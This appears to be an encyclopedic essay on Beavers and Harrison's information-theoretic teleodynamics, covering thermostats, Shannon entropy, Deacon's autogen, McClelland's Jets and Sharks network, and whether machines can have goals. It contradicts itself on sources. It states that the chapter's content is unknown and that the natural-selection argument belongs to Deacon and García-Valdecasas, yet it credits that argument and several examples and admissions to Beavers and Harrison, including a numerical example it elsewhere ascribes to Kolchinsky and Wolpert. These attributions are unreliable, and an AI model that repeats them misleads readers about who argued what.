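# Beavers and Harrison's information-theoretic teleodynamics of natural and artificial agents

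## Goals, information and the origins of the work

Information-theoretic teleodynamics is an approach to goal-directed behaviour in living things and machines. The philosopher Anthony F. Beavers and his co-author Christopher D. Harrison put it forward in *Information-Theoretic Teleodynamics in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2012). Behaviour is goal-directed when it tends towards an end state and adjusts to disturbances. A hungry animal that goes round a fence to reach its food behaves this way, and so, in a weaker sense, does a thermostat. Philosophers call explaining a thing or an action by the end it serves teleology. Beavers and Harrison approached the subject with information theory, which measures uncertainty, and dynamics, the study of how systems change over time. The word "teleodynamics" comes from Terrence Deacon, a biological anthropologist at Berkeley, whose book *Incomplete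 Nature* appeared shortly before their chapter.

### The authors and the chapter

Beavers came to this work from ethics. His 1990 doctoral dissertation at Marquette University was called *The Metaphysics of Affectivity and Ethical Responsibility*. Its abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, describes an attempt to found ethics on feeling, in the style of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas. Beavers argued that nobody may dismiss emotion as merely subjective, and he tied it to real persons who exist beyond anyone's interpretation of them. Two years earlier he had published a commentary on Aristotle's definition of nature as the source of "being moved". Some translators had made the phrase active, which Beavers thought could mislead. The grammar bears on whether a thing moves itself or something else moves it, which is close to the question he later took up with Harrison.

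Beavers spent his career at the University of Evansville in Indiana. According to the Center for Philosophy of Science's *Anthony Beavers* profile, he was founding director of its cognitive science programme. He still directed the programme in April 2013, but news items from the University of Evansville (2017) show that by that September Derek Jones had the post and Beavers chaired the department of philosophy and religion. His laboratory began in the mid-1990s by building search engines for scholars and later turned to models of thinking, mainly dynamic associative networks. The University of Evansville's *Cognitive Science Modeling Laboratory* page describes these networks, which use information theory to set the strength of their connections.

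Around the time of the chapter, Beavers was working on several overlapping subjects. His introduction to the philosophy of information, the field that asks what information is and what follows from the answer, circulated online for six years before a journal published it in 2016. In October 2012 he received the World Technology Award in Ethics for work on why existing moral frameworks are poorly suited to the information age. He was also writing about whether a machine could be moral, and has continued to work on that question since.

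The publisher, World Scientific, dates the joint chapter to 18 October 2012. The chapter's identifier contains the ISBN of the electronic edition of *A Computable Universe*, a collection that the computer scientist Hector Zenil edited for the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. Citations date the book to either 2012 or 2013 because the hardback, Zenil (2012), *A Computable Universe*, came out on 21 December 2012, while the library record of the electronic edition, Zenil (2013), *A computable universe understanding and exploring nature as computation*, is dated 2013.

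Beavers and Harrison's work appears in a volume in which many contributors think that the universe itself computes, and that our computers only reprogram a small part of it. Others in the volume disagree. Zenil (2012), in *Introducing the Computable Universe*, adds that information exists in the world only if some physical process carries it. This condition matters to anyone who hopes to explain goals by information, because it rules out information that exists apart from matter and directs events towards their ends.

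### Why goals are a puzzle

Suppose a woman crosses a room to close a window. The closed window explains her walk, even though causes normally come before their effects and the window is still open when she sets off. It may even be stuck and never close.

*Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* (von Glasersfeld, 1990) traces the term "teleology" to a Latin treatise that the philosopher Christian Wolff published in 1728. Distrust of explanations that appeal to goals is older than the term. *A thermodynamic basis for teleological causality* (Deacon and García-Valdecasas, 2023) cites Francis Bacon, who thought final causes made trouble for science, and Spinoza, who complained that they turn nature upside down by treating an effect as a cause. Later writers called this problem backward causation, because a state that does not yet exist would have to influence the process that leads to it.

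The woman's behaviour is easy to explain because she has the closed window in mind before she gets up, and a thought she has now can move her now. But most goal-directed creatures have no such thoughts, or none that anyone can identify. In 1958 the biologist Colin Pittendrigh suggested a neutral word, "teleonomy", for their behaviour. A biologist using it would say that a sea turtle swims to the beach *and* lays its eggs, not that it swims there *in order to* lay them. Deacon and García-Valdecasas reply that a new word only lets biologists avoid the problem.

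Beavers and Harrison are more respectful of natural selection, and they grant that it produces well-fitted organisms without anticipating anything. But selection needs a surplus of varied offspring, and producing them takes energy and a metabolism already organised to direct that energy to the task. So selection presupposes some of the end-directed activity it is supposed to explain. This is a fair objection to anyone who explains all teleology by natural selection. A biologist who only wants to explain a particular trait, such as a turtle's flippers, can accept the objection and still use natural selection to explain it.

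### A thermostat and its goal

In 1943 Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow proposed a more mechanical answer, that negative feedback accounts for apparent purpose. In negative feedback, a device compares some quantity with a set value and does work to shrink the difference. Their answer became central to cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines.

The easiest way to see that this needs no foresight is to write a thermostat down as a dynamical system, meaning a system that one describes by its state and by a rule for how that state changes. Take a room in winter with 0 °C outside. The state is a single number, the room's temperature *T*. Each minute the room loses 2 per cent of the difference between inside and outside, and the furnace, if it is running, adds one degree. The thermostat runs the furnace whenever *T* is below 20. The rule is then:

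next *T* = *T* − 0.02*T* + *h*, where *h* = 1 if *T* is below 20, and *h* = 0 otherwise.

The room starts at 18 and warms to 18.6, 19.3, 19.9 and 20.5 over the next four minutes. The furnace cuts out, the room cools to 20.1 and then 19.7, and the furnace starts again. After that, the temperature stays between 19.6 and 20.6. Opening a window doubles the heat loss to 4 per cent a minute. The furnace then runs for longer stretches, and the room stays between 19.2 and 20.2. Propping the door open as well raises the loss to 6 per cent, and the thermostat can no longer control the temperature. The furnace runs without a break, and the room settles just under 17.

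The thermostat's rule switches the furnace according to the gap between the current dial setting, 20, and the current temperature reading. It does not depend on any later temperature. The behaviour tends towards an end and recovers from disturbance, within limits, but all its causes come before their effects.

Returning to the same state after a disturbance doesn't seem to be enough for a goal. A marble in a bowl also rolls back to the bottom when someone nudges it, but hardly anyone would say it has a purpose. Deacon and García-Valdecasas call a process "terminal" if it runs down until no further change in that direction is possible, as when sugar spreads evenly through tea or a thrown ball comes to rest. A "target-directed" process does work, from some local source, to hold a state in which things would not otherwise settle. The marble's return to the bottom is terminal, while the heating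 of the room is at least a candidate for being target-directed, since without the furnace the room would cool to the temperature of the street.

Calling both of them dynamical systems therefore explains very little. Writing about theories of the mind, Randall Beer argues in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science* that the mathematical idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. One has to say what kind of dynamics a goal requires. The goal of keeping the room at 20 degrees also belongs to the person who set the thermostat, who would be cold if the furnace broke. Deacon and García-Valdecasas think that teleological work always benefits some recipient in the end, and a thermostat does not benefit from a warm room.

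### Measuring uncertainty in bits

However, the thermostat does act on information about whether the room is below 20 degrees. Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory in 1948, provided a way to measure how much information that is.

Shannon entropy is a measure, in bits, of uncertainty about which of several possibilities holds. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the entropy is

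*H* = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

When all *n* possibilities are equally likely, this equals log₂ *n*. If *n* is a power of 2, that is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the answer by halving the possibilities each time. Suppose one of eight people has won a raffle, and each is equally likely to be the winner. Identifying the winner takes 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. If someone then mentions that the winner has a beard, and only two of the eight do, 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the remark provided 2 bits.

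If the remark had been that the winner has *no* beard, six candidates would remain. That would leave about 2.58 bits of uncertainty, so the remark would give only 0.42 bits. Learning that the winner has a rare property gives more information than learning that they have a common one. The question "does the winner have a beard?" yields about 0.81 bits on average, since the answer gives 2 bits a quarter of the time and 0.42 bits the rest of the time. The initial uncertainty also depends on prior knowledge. If one person had bought half the tickets and the other seven had shared the rest equally, it would be 2.4 bits instead of 3.

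Counting bits measures uncertainty but not meaning. Finding one murderer among eight equally likely suspects takes 3 bits, as does any other choice among eight equally likely options. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, recall that Shannon was working on the accurate transmission of messages and deliberately left aside what, if anything, they meant. They note that one common way to fill this gap is to start from an idealised system with a goal assigned from outside, usually some quantity to maximise or minimise. The thermostat is such a system. It gets at most one bit a minute from its thermometer, and that bit matters only because someone has set a target temperature on the dial. An account that derives goals from information cannot start with a goal assigned in this way.

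Physicists had already connected information with purpose through thermodynamics. Entropy in the older, thermodynamic sense is roughly how far a system has run down towards an even, featureless state, and the second law of thermodynamics holds that it does not fall in an isolated system. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being, now called Maxwell's demon, at a channel between two containers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one container heats up and the other cools, apparently without using any energy. The demon creates this order by acting on what it knows about the molecules. Leo Szilard worked out in 1929 how much energy it takes to measure the molecules, and Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing information increases physical entropy. Overall, the demon cannot violate the second law. Deacon and García-Valdecasas accept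 this, and observe that it limits what a purposeful system can do but does not show that purposeful systems don't exist.

### Deacon's three levels

Deacon's own proposal sorts processes into three levels, each built on the one below. Doyle (2012) explains them clearly in a review of *Incomplete Nature* and criticizes their names, with some justification.

The lowest of Deacon's three levels is ordinary thermodynamic change, which he calls homeodynamics. Differences disappear at this level, as when hot and cold water mix until they are lukewarm. The second level is self-organisation, or morphodynamics, in which a flow of energy or material produces regular form that nobody imposed. Examples include snow crystals, whirlpools and the hexagonal cells that form in a pan of oil heated from below. Deacon places the origin of both life and purpose at the third level, teleodynamics.

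Proponents of teleodynamics hold that a living thing is more than a very elaborate whirlpool, so the middle level cannot fully account for it. According to the website *Teleodynamics*, which collects writings on the theory, the whirlpool in an emptying bath is orderly, but its order makes the water drain faster, so it uses up the conditions that sustain it. García-Valdecasas (2022), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, applies this claim to every self-organised system. That seems a little strong for a pan of oil on a steady flame, where the convection cells last as long as the gas does, and in the later paper he and Deacon allow that the tendency does no harm while the supply lasts. This concession does not affect their further point that the pan has no means of keeping the flame lit and no "self" for the hexagonal cells to preserve.

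Deacon proposes a model he calls the autogen to explain how a system could keep its order without running down. The autogen is an imaginary particle, about as simple as a virus, that links two self-organising chemical processes.

One process is reciprocal catalysis, in which molecule A speeds up the formation of molecule B and B speeds up the formation of A, so both multiply rapidly from the surrounding raw material. Left alone, the reaction uses up its raw material and the catalysts drift apart. The other process is the self-assembly of a shell. Certain molecules fit together like tiles to form a closed container, as in the coats of viruses, but the growing shell depletes the supply of these molecules and growth stalls.

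If the catalysis also produces shell molecules as a by-product, shells will form most readily where catalysis is fastest, because shell molecules are most plentiful there. A shell that closes there will probably trap some of the catalysts A and B, which can then neither drift apart nor consume the remaining raw material. Each process thus supplies what the other lacked and stops it before it runs out of material. If something later breaks the shell where raw material is available, catalysis starts again and produces more shell molecules until a container closes. With enough material, two containers may form where there was one.

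The autogen tends towards an end state, the closed particle, and returns to it after damage. Molecules from the last closed particle remain in the broken one, and their arrangement makes another closure likely, so the closed state does not act from the future. A thermostat also works towards a target, but no one sets the target for the autogen, and its activity preserves the autogen itself. For this reason Deacon and García-Valdecasas call it teleological and reject the milder "teleonomic", the word Doyle would have preferred for the third level.

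The autogen model shows that end-directedness without a designer or backward causation is coherent, given familiar kinds of chemistry. Deacon and García-Valdecasas present the autogen as something chemists could make and test. They also claim that at least two processes linked in this way are both necessary and sufficient for teleology, but one hypothetical molecule cannot rule out other ways of producing it. The autogen is also an odd model for life, since its target state is to sit inert in a shell, whereas a bacterium has to keep working to stay alive.

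It is unclear where machines fit in this scheme. Doyle reports that Deacon sharply distinguishes machines from organisms, because people assemble machines from parts while organisms assemble themselves. Yet Deacon and García-Valdecasas also hold that a great many physical processes could take the autogen's form, and they do not say that all of these must be alive. Beavers and Harrison include both natural and artificial systems in their title, but the artificial systems Beavers had built were networks that ran on a computer. Unlike an autogen, these have no shell to repair and no chemical reactions that can run down.

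## How the networks work and what the joint account claims

Zenil placed the joint chapter first in the part of *A Computable Universe* on computation and physics, just before Edward Fredkin's chapter on discrete processes. The chapters on cells and bacteria are in an earlier part. The public record of Beavers and Harrison's chapter has no abstract, so this report cannot describe the chapter's definition of teleodynamics, its models or their results. Deacon and García-Valdecasas made the argument that natural selection presupposes end-directed activity, which was earlier credited to Beavers and Harrison.

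Two years before the chapter, Beavers wrote *Typicality Effects and Resilience in Evolving Dynamic Associative Networks*, a paper on the kind of network his laboratory was building. He started from a well-known model of memory that uses two imaginary street gangs as its example.

### Jets and Sharks

In 1981 the psychologist James McClelland built a small network that stores facts about 27 gang members (15 Jets and 12 Sharks). It records each man's name, gang, age bracket, education, marital status and occupation. Art, for example, is a single Jet in his 40s who has a junior high school education and sells drugs. The model became a standard teaching example. Dennis (1997), in *The Interactive Activation and Competition Network*, uses it to show what makes neural networks useful for processing information, and Gureckis Lab's *Interactive Activation and Competition Model* lets visitors click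 on a gang member and watch the effects spread.

The network consists of units whose activation rises and falls. As University College Dublin's *Lab 2* explains, the units form groups, one for each feature. The age group has a unit for "20s", one for "30s" and one for "40s". Units in the same group inhibit one another, because nobody can be in his 20s and his 30s at once. Each man also has a central unit, with excitatory connections to all his features. Activating the name "Art" therefore activates Art's central unit, which activates "Jet", "40s", "single" and the rest. Activation also spreads in the other direction, so someone who has forgotten Art's name can find it by activating his features.

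The units update in rounds, or cycles. In each cycle, a unit adds up its net input, which is any cue from outside plus the activation of its active neighbours, each multiplied by the strength of the connection. Inhibitory connections have negative strengths. If the net input is positive, the unit's activation *a* changes by

(ceiling − *a*) × net input − decay × (*a* − resting level).

The first term pushes the activation up, by less and less as it approaches the ceiling, and the second pulls it back towards rest. When the net input is negative, (*a* − floor) replaces (ceiling − *a*), so the first term pushes the activation down towards the floor.

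Suppose the unit "20s" gets a steady input of 0.20 and "30s" gets 0.18. With a ceiling of 1, a floor of −0.2, a resting level of −0.1 and a decay of 0.1, they would settle at 0.63 and 0.61 if they had no effect on each other. If each instead inhibits the other with a strength of 0.5, both rise at first, reaching 0.31 and 0.21 after four cycles. Then "30s" starts to fall, which lets "20s" rise further, and they end up at 0.63 and −0.16. The network settles on one age even when the evidence only slightly favours it. Teaching notes from the University of Queensland point out that amplifying small differences in this way is useful when the units stand for mutually exclusive hypotheses.

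McClelland's network can also generalise about a gang, even though it stores only individuals. Nine of the 15 Jets are in their 20s, nine left school after junior high, and nine are single, so activating "Jet" tends to activate those three features together. They describe the average Jet, although nobody entered that description and no Jet has all three features.

### What Beavers changed

Beavers presented his paper at an Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) symposium on resilience, robustness and evolvability, and it appears in AAAI's *Complex Adaptive Systems* (2010). According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he rebuilt McClelland's dataset as a nonlinear dynamic system, in which effects are not simply proportional to their causes. Nonlinearity alone would not distinguish it from McClelland's network, where doubling a unit's input does not double its activation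 because of the ceiling.

Beavers wanted to find out which parameters such a system needs. He suggested a few, concerning what he called "diffusion" and "infusion" values. Judging by the ordinary meanings of the words, diffusion may be activation spreading out from a node and infusion activation flowing into one, but this is an inference, not his definition.

The paper belonged to a larger project on agent-based cognitive models. In an agent-based model, many simple units each follow their own rules, and the modeller watches what they do together. The agents need not be intelligent. Beavers's laboratory, for instance, used the method to explore traffic light patterns in Evansville. He hoped to build such models with what he called "initial associative intelligence". The 2010 paper is a preliminary study of how the agents in such a model might affect each other and, according to its abstract,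 does not present an agent-based model itself.

According to the University of Evansville's general description of dynamic associative networks, Beavers's laboratory added nodes wherever they improved performance and trained the networks on individual cases. The strengths, or weights, of the connections were never fixed, because the network computed them by information-theoretic methods. In a standard artificial neural network, by contrast, the designer chooses the structure in advance and training then sets the weights.

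The laboratory's description includes no formula for the weights. One simple possibility, for illustration only, is to weight a property by how much one learns from hearing that a gang member has it. Four of the 27 men are in their 40s, so "40s" would get a weight of log₂(27/4), or about 2.75 bits. Thirteen are in their 30s, so "30s" would get only 1.05. If another man in his 40s joined, the weights would become 2.49 and 1.11. Updating them would require only a recount, without retraining the network.

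The laboratory calls the ability to add information without retraining "a genuine advantage over more traditional models". It probably is one when the facts already come as lists of objects and properties. But much of the appeal of standard neural networks is that they can learn useful properties from raw data such as photographs. The laboratory did try something similar, with a network that recognised simple shapes anywhere in an artificial visual field.

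Other researchers have built more biologically realistic models of the gangs. Middlesex University's *Jets and Sharks* replaced McClelland's single units with groups of 200 simulated neurons. This network first learned the individual features, then learned each man from his features presented together. Beavers instead moved towards simple parts whose interactions a modeller could control with a few numbers.

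### When one Jet is more typical than another

Some members of a category are better examples of it than others. In an example from the psychologist Michael Dieciuc, sparrows and crows are more representative of birds than penguins and ostriches. A network that stores only individuals has no entry for a typical bird or a typical Jet, so any typicality has to come from how activation spreads.

This example with three men, which does not use Beavers's formula, illustrates how much depends on the rule for spreading activation. A and B are Jets, in their 20s and single. C is a Jet, in his 30s and single. The cue "Jet" gives each man an activation of 1/3, which he splits equally between his other two properties. So "20s" gets 1/3, "single" gets 1/2 and "30s" gets 1/6. The properties then pass activation back to the men, which they could do in two obvious ways.

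| | Each property passes its full value to every holder | Each property divides its value among its holders |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| C | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Under the first rule, A and B are more typical Jets than C, and under the second, all three tie. They have to tie because each man puts 1/6 into each of his properties, so a property with *n* holders receives *n*/6. Dividing that by *n* gives each holder 1/6 back.

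But the tie breaks if the network of Jets gains a Shark, D, who is also single and in his 30s. The cue "Jet" doesn't reach D directly, but he now receives a share when "single" and "30s" divide their values. C's value drops to 5/24, while A's and B's drop only to 7/24, so A and B are again more typical than C.

The first rule therefore gives a property more weight when many Jets have it, while the second gives it more weight when Jets make up a larger proportion of those who have it. Beaks are very common among birds, but they would count for less under the second rule if the network also contained many octopuses, which have beaks too.

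The two rules rank the Jets differently when each is applied once to McClelland's full dataset without the names. Under the first, six men tie as the most typical Jet: Mike, John, Lance, Pete, Fred and Ralph. Under the second, Jim and George come first, and Mike and Ralph fall to joint eleventh out of 15. Mike and Ralph are in their 30s, as are two other Jets and nine Sharks.

Neither rule distinguishes a Jet from a Shark with similar traits. Ken, a Shark, gets exactly the same score as Pete and Fred under both rules because he matches them in age, education and marital status. His different occupation has no effect, since each of the three occupations has five Jets and four Sharks. Only the direct connection to "Jet" separates Pete and Fred from Ken.

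The first rule also increases the total activation. In the example with three men, the cue puts in a total of 1, and after one pass the men's activations add up to 7/3. With repeated passes the values would grow without limit, so a modeller using this rule would need something like McClelland's ceiling and decay to contain them. Dividing the values keeps the total at 1.

Two reasonable rules give different results about who is typical, and in a small enough world one of them makes everyone equally typical. Typicality in an associative network is therefore weak evidence that the network resembles human memory, unless the modeller had an independent reason for choosing the rule.

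### Damage and bad cues

Beavers also studied resilience, a system's ability to keep working despite damage or bad input. Jets and Sharks is convenient for examining it, and a version of the program on ActiveState includes two suitable tests.

In one test, the program activates "Shark", "20s", "junior high", "single" and "burglar". Nobody in the dataset has all five properties, so an ordinary database search for them would find no one. Ken has four and differs only in education, while no one else has more than three. His central unit therefore gets the most support, and competition suppresses the others.

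In the other test, the program cuts the connection between Lance and "burglar" and then activates "Lance". The network still fills in "burglar", which happens to be right, based on men who resemble him. Like Lance, John is a married Jet in his 20s who left education after junior high school, and he is a burglar. Four other men match Lance on three of those four properties, and three of them are burglars too.

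The network's guess would not always be right. Ike is a single Shark in his 30s, a bookmaker who left education after junior high school. The man most like him, Neal, has the same gang, age, marital status and occupation but finished high school, and most of the other close matches don't point to junior high either. If the network lost the connection to Ike's education, it would probably produce "high school" as readily as it produced "burglar" for Lance.

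This kind of resilience comes from redundancy in the data. Gang members resemble one another, so the network can often fill in a missing fact about one of them from the others. This works best for typical members and worst for unusual ones, which may be why Beavers treated typicality and resilience together. The network does not repair the damage, and the connection between Lance and "burglar" is still missing after it gives the right answer.

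### From recalling to pursuing

The title of Beavers's 2010 paper refers to typicality and resilience, and the title of the 2012 chapter refers to teleodynamics. This suggests he wanted to get from associations to goals, which is a large step.

The network has no preference for Ken, although finding him from a faulty description looks a little like goal-directed behaviour. The network tends towards a stable pattern and reaches it in spite of a disturbance, but so does the marble in its bowl. Activation flows through the network until excitation and inhibition balance, and a different cue would have led to a different stable pattern.

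Suppose the leader of the Jets needs a married burglar in his 20s. He gives the network those three properties, and it returns John and Lance. He calls John, who turns out to be in jail, so he calls Lance. If Lance refuses, the leader might still get the burglary done by offering more money, settling for a single man or putting it off. The network, given the same cue, returns John and Lance again. Someone could make its answer more useful by adding a node for "in jail" and connecting it to John. But only the gang leader noticed that the first answer had failed and cared that it had.

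A thermostat stores much less information than the Jets and Sharks network, but it can detect that it has missed its target and respond. Prediction would also help, because a system that can predict the results of its actions can choose between them. Students in Beavers's laboratory spent two years building networks to predict the winners of American football games and reached 70 per cent accuracy. The laboratory compares this with a coin toss, but a stronger baseline is picking the bookmakers' favourite, which is right about two times in three. The networks could forecast the games but had no way to affect them.

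Beavers's networks could be used for control. The laboratory built one that switched from one subnetwork to another when a single stimulus appeared, and another that carried out standard machine-level operations on an eight-bit register, a small store that a processor works on. With operations like these, an associative network connected to a thermometer and a furnace could serve as a thermostat.

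Some philosophers would ask for more than that. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, also treat goals as attractors, states that a system tends to settle into, but their attractors are temporary and arise in a creature's continuing exchange between sensing and moving. These goals also fit together as means and ends, and ultimately help to maintain the creature's own organisation. A network with a thermometer and a furnace would sense and act in a simple way, but keeping the room warm would not help to maintain the network, which would run just as well in a freezing room.

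## Whether an artificial system can have goals of its own

The title of Beavers and Harrison's chapter puts natural and artificial systems under one account. Any account that broad invites an argument that machines can have goals:

1. A system has a goal if its dynamics bring it to an end state and return it there after a disturbance.
2. The flow of information through the system produces those dynamics.
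3. A machine can have the same flow of information as an organism.
4. So a machine can have goals in the sense that an organism does.

This is a reconstruction, not an argument known to be Beavers and Harrison's own.

### Room for failure

A thermostat meets the condition in step 1, within limits. So does a bacterium that follows chemical traces to food, since it turns back towards the food if a current pushes it off course. Its "end state" is a little loose, because it goes on eating, swimming and dividing after it finds food. An associative network also meets the condition, because it settles into a stable pattern of activation and returns to it after a small disturbance.

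The condition is easy to meet, but it has a more serious problem, which Barandiaran and Rama pointed out in 2025. If a goal is whatever state a system settles into, no system can fail to reach its goal. They add that death would then be the main goal of every living thing, since that is the state all living things eventually settle into.

When a thermostat is set to 20 degrees but both the window and the door are open, the room settles just under 17 and returns there after a disturbance. By step 1, just under 17 is now the goal. The network that loses the record of Ike's education and fills in "high school" has also reached its goal, although Ike left after junior high. If the thermostat's goal is still 20 because the dial is set to 20, then the goal comes from the person who turned the dial, and the dynamics no longer explain it.

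Barandiaran and Rama illustrate failure to reach a goal with an experiment by the psychologist Jean Piaget on infants of 8 to 12 months. An adult hides a toy in place A, and the infant finds it there. After at least three rounds of this, the adult hides the toy in place B while the infant watches. A few seconds later, the infant reaches for A again. Infants look at other people more after searching in the wrong place, and psychologists told Barandiaran and Rama that some infants then go straight on to B. This is much easier to explain if the infants wanted the toy than if their goal was just the place where the reach ended, because then they would already have succeeded at A.

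For this reason, Barandiaran and Rama pay close attention to what a creature does after it fails. Their example is a party guest who wants ginger ale in a favourite glass. There is none in the fridge, so the guest tries the pantry, then a shop, then a café. If the café had none either, the guest would have to give up on ginger ale and find another way to feel at home at the party. Each goal is a constraint on what the guest does next, and each serves a wider goal. The widest is to maintain the web of habits and skills that Barandiaran and Rama treat as the guest's identity.

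A robot that finishes a task may stop only because it has run out of instructions. If it fails, it may record the word "failed" and do nothing more. Barandiaran and Rama conclude that artefacts can be goal-directed, towards ends that designers or users give them, without having purposes of their own.

A car's navigation system tries another route whenever a road is closed, so that ability can't be what separates people from machines. Their case depends mainly on self-maintenance at the top of the hierarchy, which is hard to define. A person on hunger strike clearly has a goal, but pursuing it threatens their life. Barandiaran and Rama could answer that the strike maintains the striker's identity as a protester. But if identity is that broad, almost any human goal would seem to qualify, and a robot with enough self-reinforcing habits might too. In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas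 makes the related objection that accounts based on a system's self-maintaining organisation cannot identify who ultimately benefits.

### Complexity and dynamical depth

Deacon, with Spyridon Koutroufinis of the Technical University of Berlin, has argued against treating machines and organisms alike. In *Complexity and Dynamical Depth* (2014), they hold that machines and organisms differ in their dynamical organisation, not in their structural complexity.

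Beavers and Harrison compare a living frog with a soup of the same molecules. By Shannon's measure, a full description of the soup would take more information, because the frog's body repeats the same patterns. Yet hardly anyone would call the soup more complex in the sense that matters for life. Adding parts or connections to a computer would therefore not make it any more like a frog.

Deacon and Koutroufinis turn Deacon's three levels (thermodynamic change, self-organisation and teleodynamics) into a measure called "dynamical depth", the number of levels nested inside a system. The levels differ in how a system deals with constraints, meaning anything that reduces the number of states the system can be in. A clock is at the first level because it gradually uses up a constraint, its wound spring, and doesn't generate new ones. To do that, it would have to rearrange its own gears. Deacon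 and Koutroufinis allow deeper levels, for instance when single-celled amoebae gather into a slime mould, but no intermediate stages between the three.

Beavers and Harrison place every computer so far built or conceived at the first level, with the clock, because mechanical devices could in principle carry out all of a computer's operations. This seems right about computation, but it doesn't show that a machine containing a computer must stay at the first level. A robot that built and fitted its own replacement parts would be doing roughly what they say a clock cannot do.

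Deacon and Koutroufinis discussed robots more fully in an earlier draft, *Information, complexity, and dynamic depth* (2012). They grant that a robot can reach its target from many starting points, despite disturbances and by routes nobody planned, and may even look for a socket to recharge its battery. But they argue that these aims come from the robot's designers.

That reply is weaker than it looks, because a bacterium did not choose its aims either but inherited them. Their better point is that a robot's behaviour does not produce the robot's own organisation. If a robot never finds a socket, it stops, but someone can charge it a month later and it will run again. A bacterium that never finds food eventually falls apart, because it needs food to keep rebuilding itself.

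### The functionalist reply

Functionalists, who define a mental state by what it does rather than what it is made of, can accept most of this, because the difference that Deacon and Koutroufinis describe is one of organisation. If organisation matters and material does not, a machine organised in the right way would have goals of its own. Deacon has little reason to object, since he and García-Valdecasas allow that many kinds of physical process could take the autogen's form.

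The reply is a good answer to the view that only cells can have goals. But it leaves open which organisation is required and whether a simulation of it would count. A programmer could simulate every molecule of an autogen. If the simulated shell broke and never closed again, the program would keep running and the computer would be unharmed.

Two systems can also have the same flow of information without having the same organisation. A lizard that moves into the sun whenever its temperature falls below some threshold acts on the same kind of yes-or-no signal as a thermostat. If the signal is wrong for long enough, the lizard dies, while the thermostat only leaves someone with a cold room. So step 3 of the argument can be true without supporting the conclusion. Some machine may still have goals of its own, but it would need more than an organism's information flow.

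### Scrambling the information

Step 2 is also too loose, because a system can carry information that has no effect on how it fares. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a creature that has 1 bit of information about which of two places has food and 1,000 bits of useless information about its surroundings. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, they propose a way to separate the useful bit, which they call semantic information, from the rest. Semantic information is information about the environment that a system needs to keep existing.

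Their test goes as follows:

1. Choose a system, its environment, a length of time, and the probabilities of their starting states.
2. Let the system run normally, and measure how well it has maintained itself by the end.
3. Go back to the start and scramble the correlations. Every state of the system and every state of the environment stays as common as before, but chance now decides which goes with which.
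4. Let the system run again under the same physical rules, and measure how much worse it does.

One of Beavers and Harrison's examples is birds that hide food in a forest and remember where. Scrambling amounts to moving each bird to a random forest. The birds keep their memories and the forests contain as much food, but the memories no longer match the hiding places, so more birds die within a year. Hurricanes moved to other stretches of warm ocean under cool air, by contrast, would be in much the same condition an hour later.

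To put a number on the loss, Kolchinsky and Wolpert need a measure of how far a system still exists, which they call its viability. They use the negative of the Shannon entropy *S* of the system's state. The value of the information is then

Δ*V* = *S*(scrambled) − *S*(actual),

with both entropies taken at the end of the chosen time. Entropy is a reasonable choice because there are so few ways to be alive. By one estimate, the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. If the bacterium's atoms could be in almost any arrangement, it is almost certainly dead.

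Beavers and Harrison worked through a numerical example of a simulated agent in a row of five places. Food is equally likely to be in any of them. The agent starts in the middle, knows where the food is, moves towards it, and eats as soon as it is in the same place as the food or next to it. If the agent goes too long without eating, it enters a high-entropy state that represents death.

The agent starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. Only about 1.37 bits of this are semantic information, because the agent can eat at once if the food is in any of the three middle places, so it gains nothing by telling those three apart. Kolchinsky and Wolpert found this figure by trying partial scrambles and keeping the one that destroyed the most information without reducing viability.

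Under a full scramble, the agent heads for a random place. It misses the food if the food is at one end of the row (a 40 per cent chance) and its target is neither that end nor the place beside it (a 60 per cent chance), so it misses 24 per cent of the time. Kolchinsky and Wolpert put the loss of viability after five steps at about 22.1 bits. They also tried an agent that moves away from food, for which the information had negative value.

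Beavers and Harrison admit that the researcher still chooses the measure of viability, which looks like another way of assigning a goal from outside. They defend the choice by arguing that nearly every other goal requires the system to exist, and that their measure applies to anything from a rock to a galaxy. They also admit that low entropy does not guarantee that a system is still itself, since a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

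Kolchinsky and Wolpert do not discuss associative networks, but one can infer how their test would apply to the Jets and Sharks network. Suppose someone scrambles the correlations between the network and the gangs, so that its records describe the wrong men. If the leader of the Jets searched for a burglar, he would get a bookmaker. But the nodes and connections would remain in the computer's memory, because the network's existence does not depend on accurate retrieval. Its information would therefore have no value to the network, even if it had value to the Jets. The result for a thermostat is similar, unless one counts the house as part of the system, since false readings in winter could cause the pipes to burst.

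Beavers's laboratory might well have deleted a network that kept giving wrong answers. If the environment includes the researchers and the test lasts a year, accurate information helps a network survive, so the network would count as having semantic information under the test. So would any software that people keep because it is useful. The test detects whether a system's survival depends on information, but not whether the system maintains itself or people maintain it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert define an autonomous agent as a system that *actively* maintains its own existence. A network that researchers look after doesn't do this, though Kolchinsky and Wolpert think a robot could in principle.

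### A learning program with an energy budget

Ter Horst and Zambrano (2026) present a program called the Distinction Engine in *Teleodynamic Learning*. As far as they know, it is the first attempt to apply teleodynamics to machine learning. They side with the functionalists because they care about how a learner's processes are coupled rather than the medium that carries them.

The program uses logical rules that a person can read to sort examples into classes, such as irises into three species by four measurements. As it learns, it adjusts its existing rules, which uses no "energy". It can also use 5 units to add a rule or 8 to split a faulty one. It starts with 10,000 units, gains 10 for each correct prediction and loses 10 for each wrong one. If the energy runs out, which ter Horst and Zambrano call "system death", the program deletes all its rules and starts again. In their view, the set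 of rules is the beneficiary that Deacon's theory requires.

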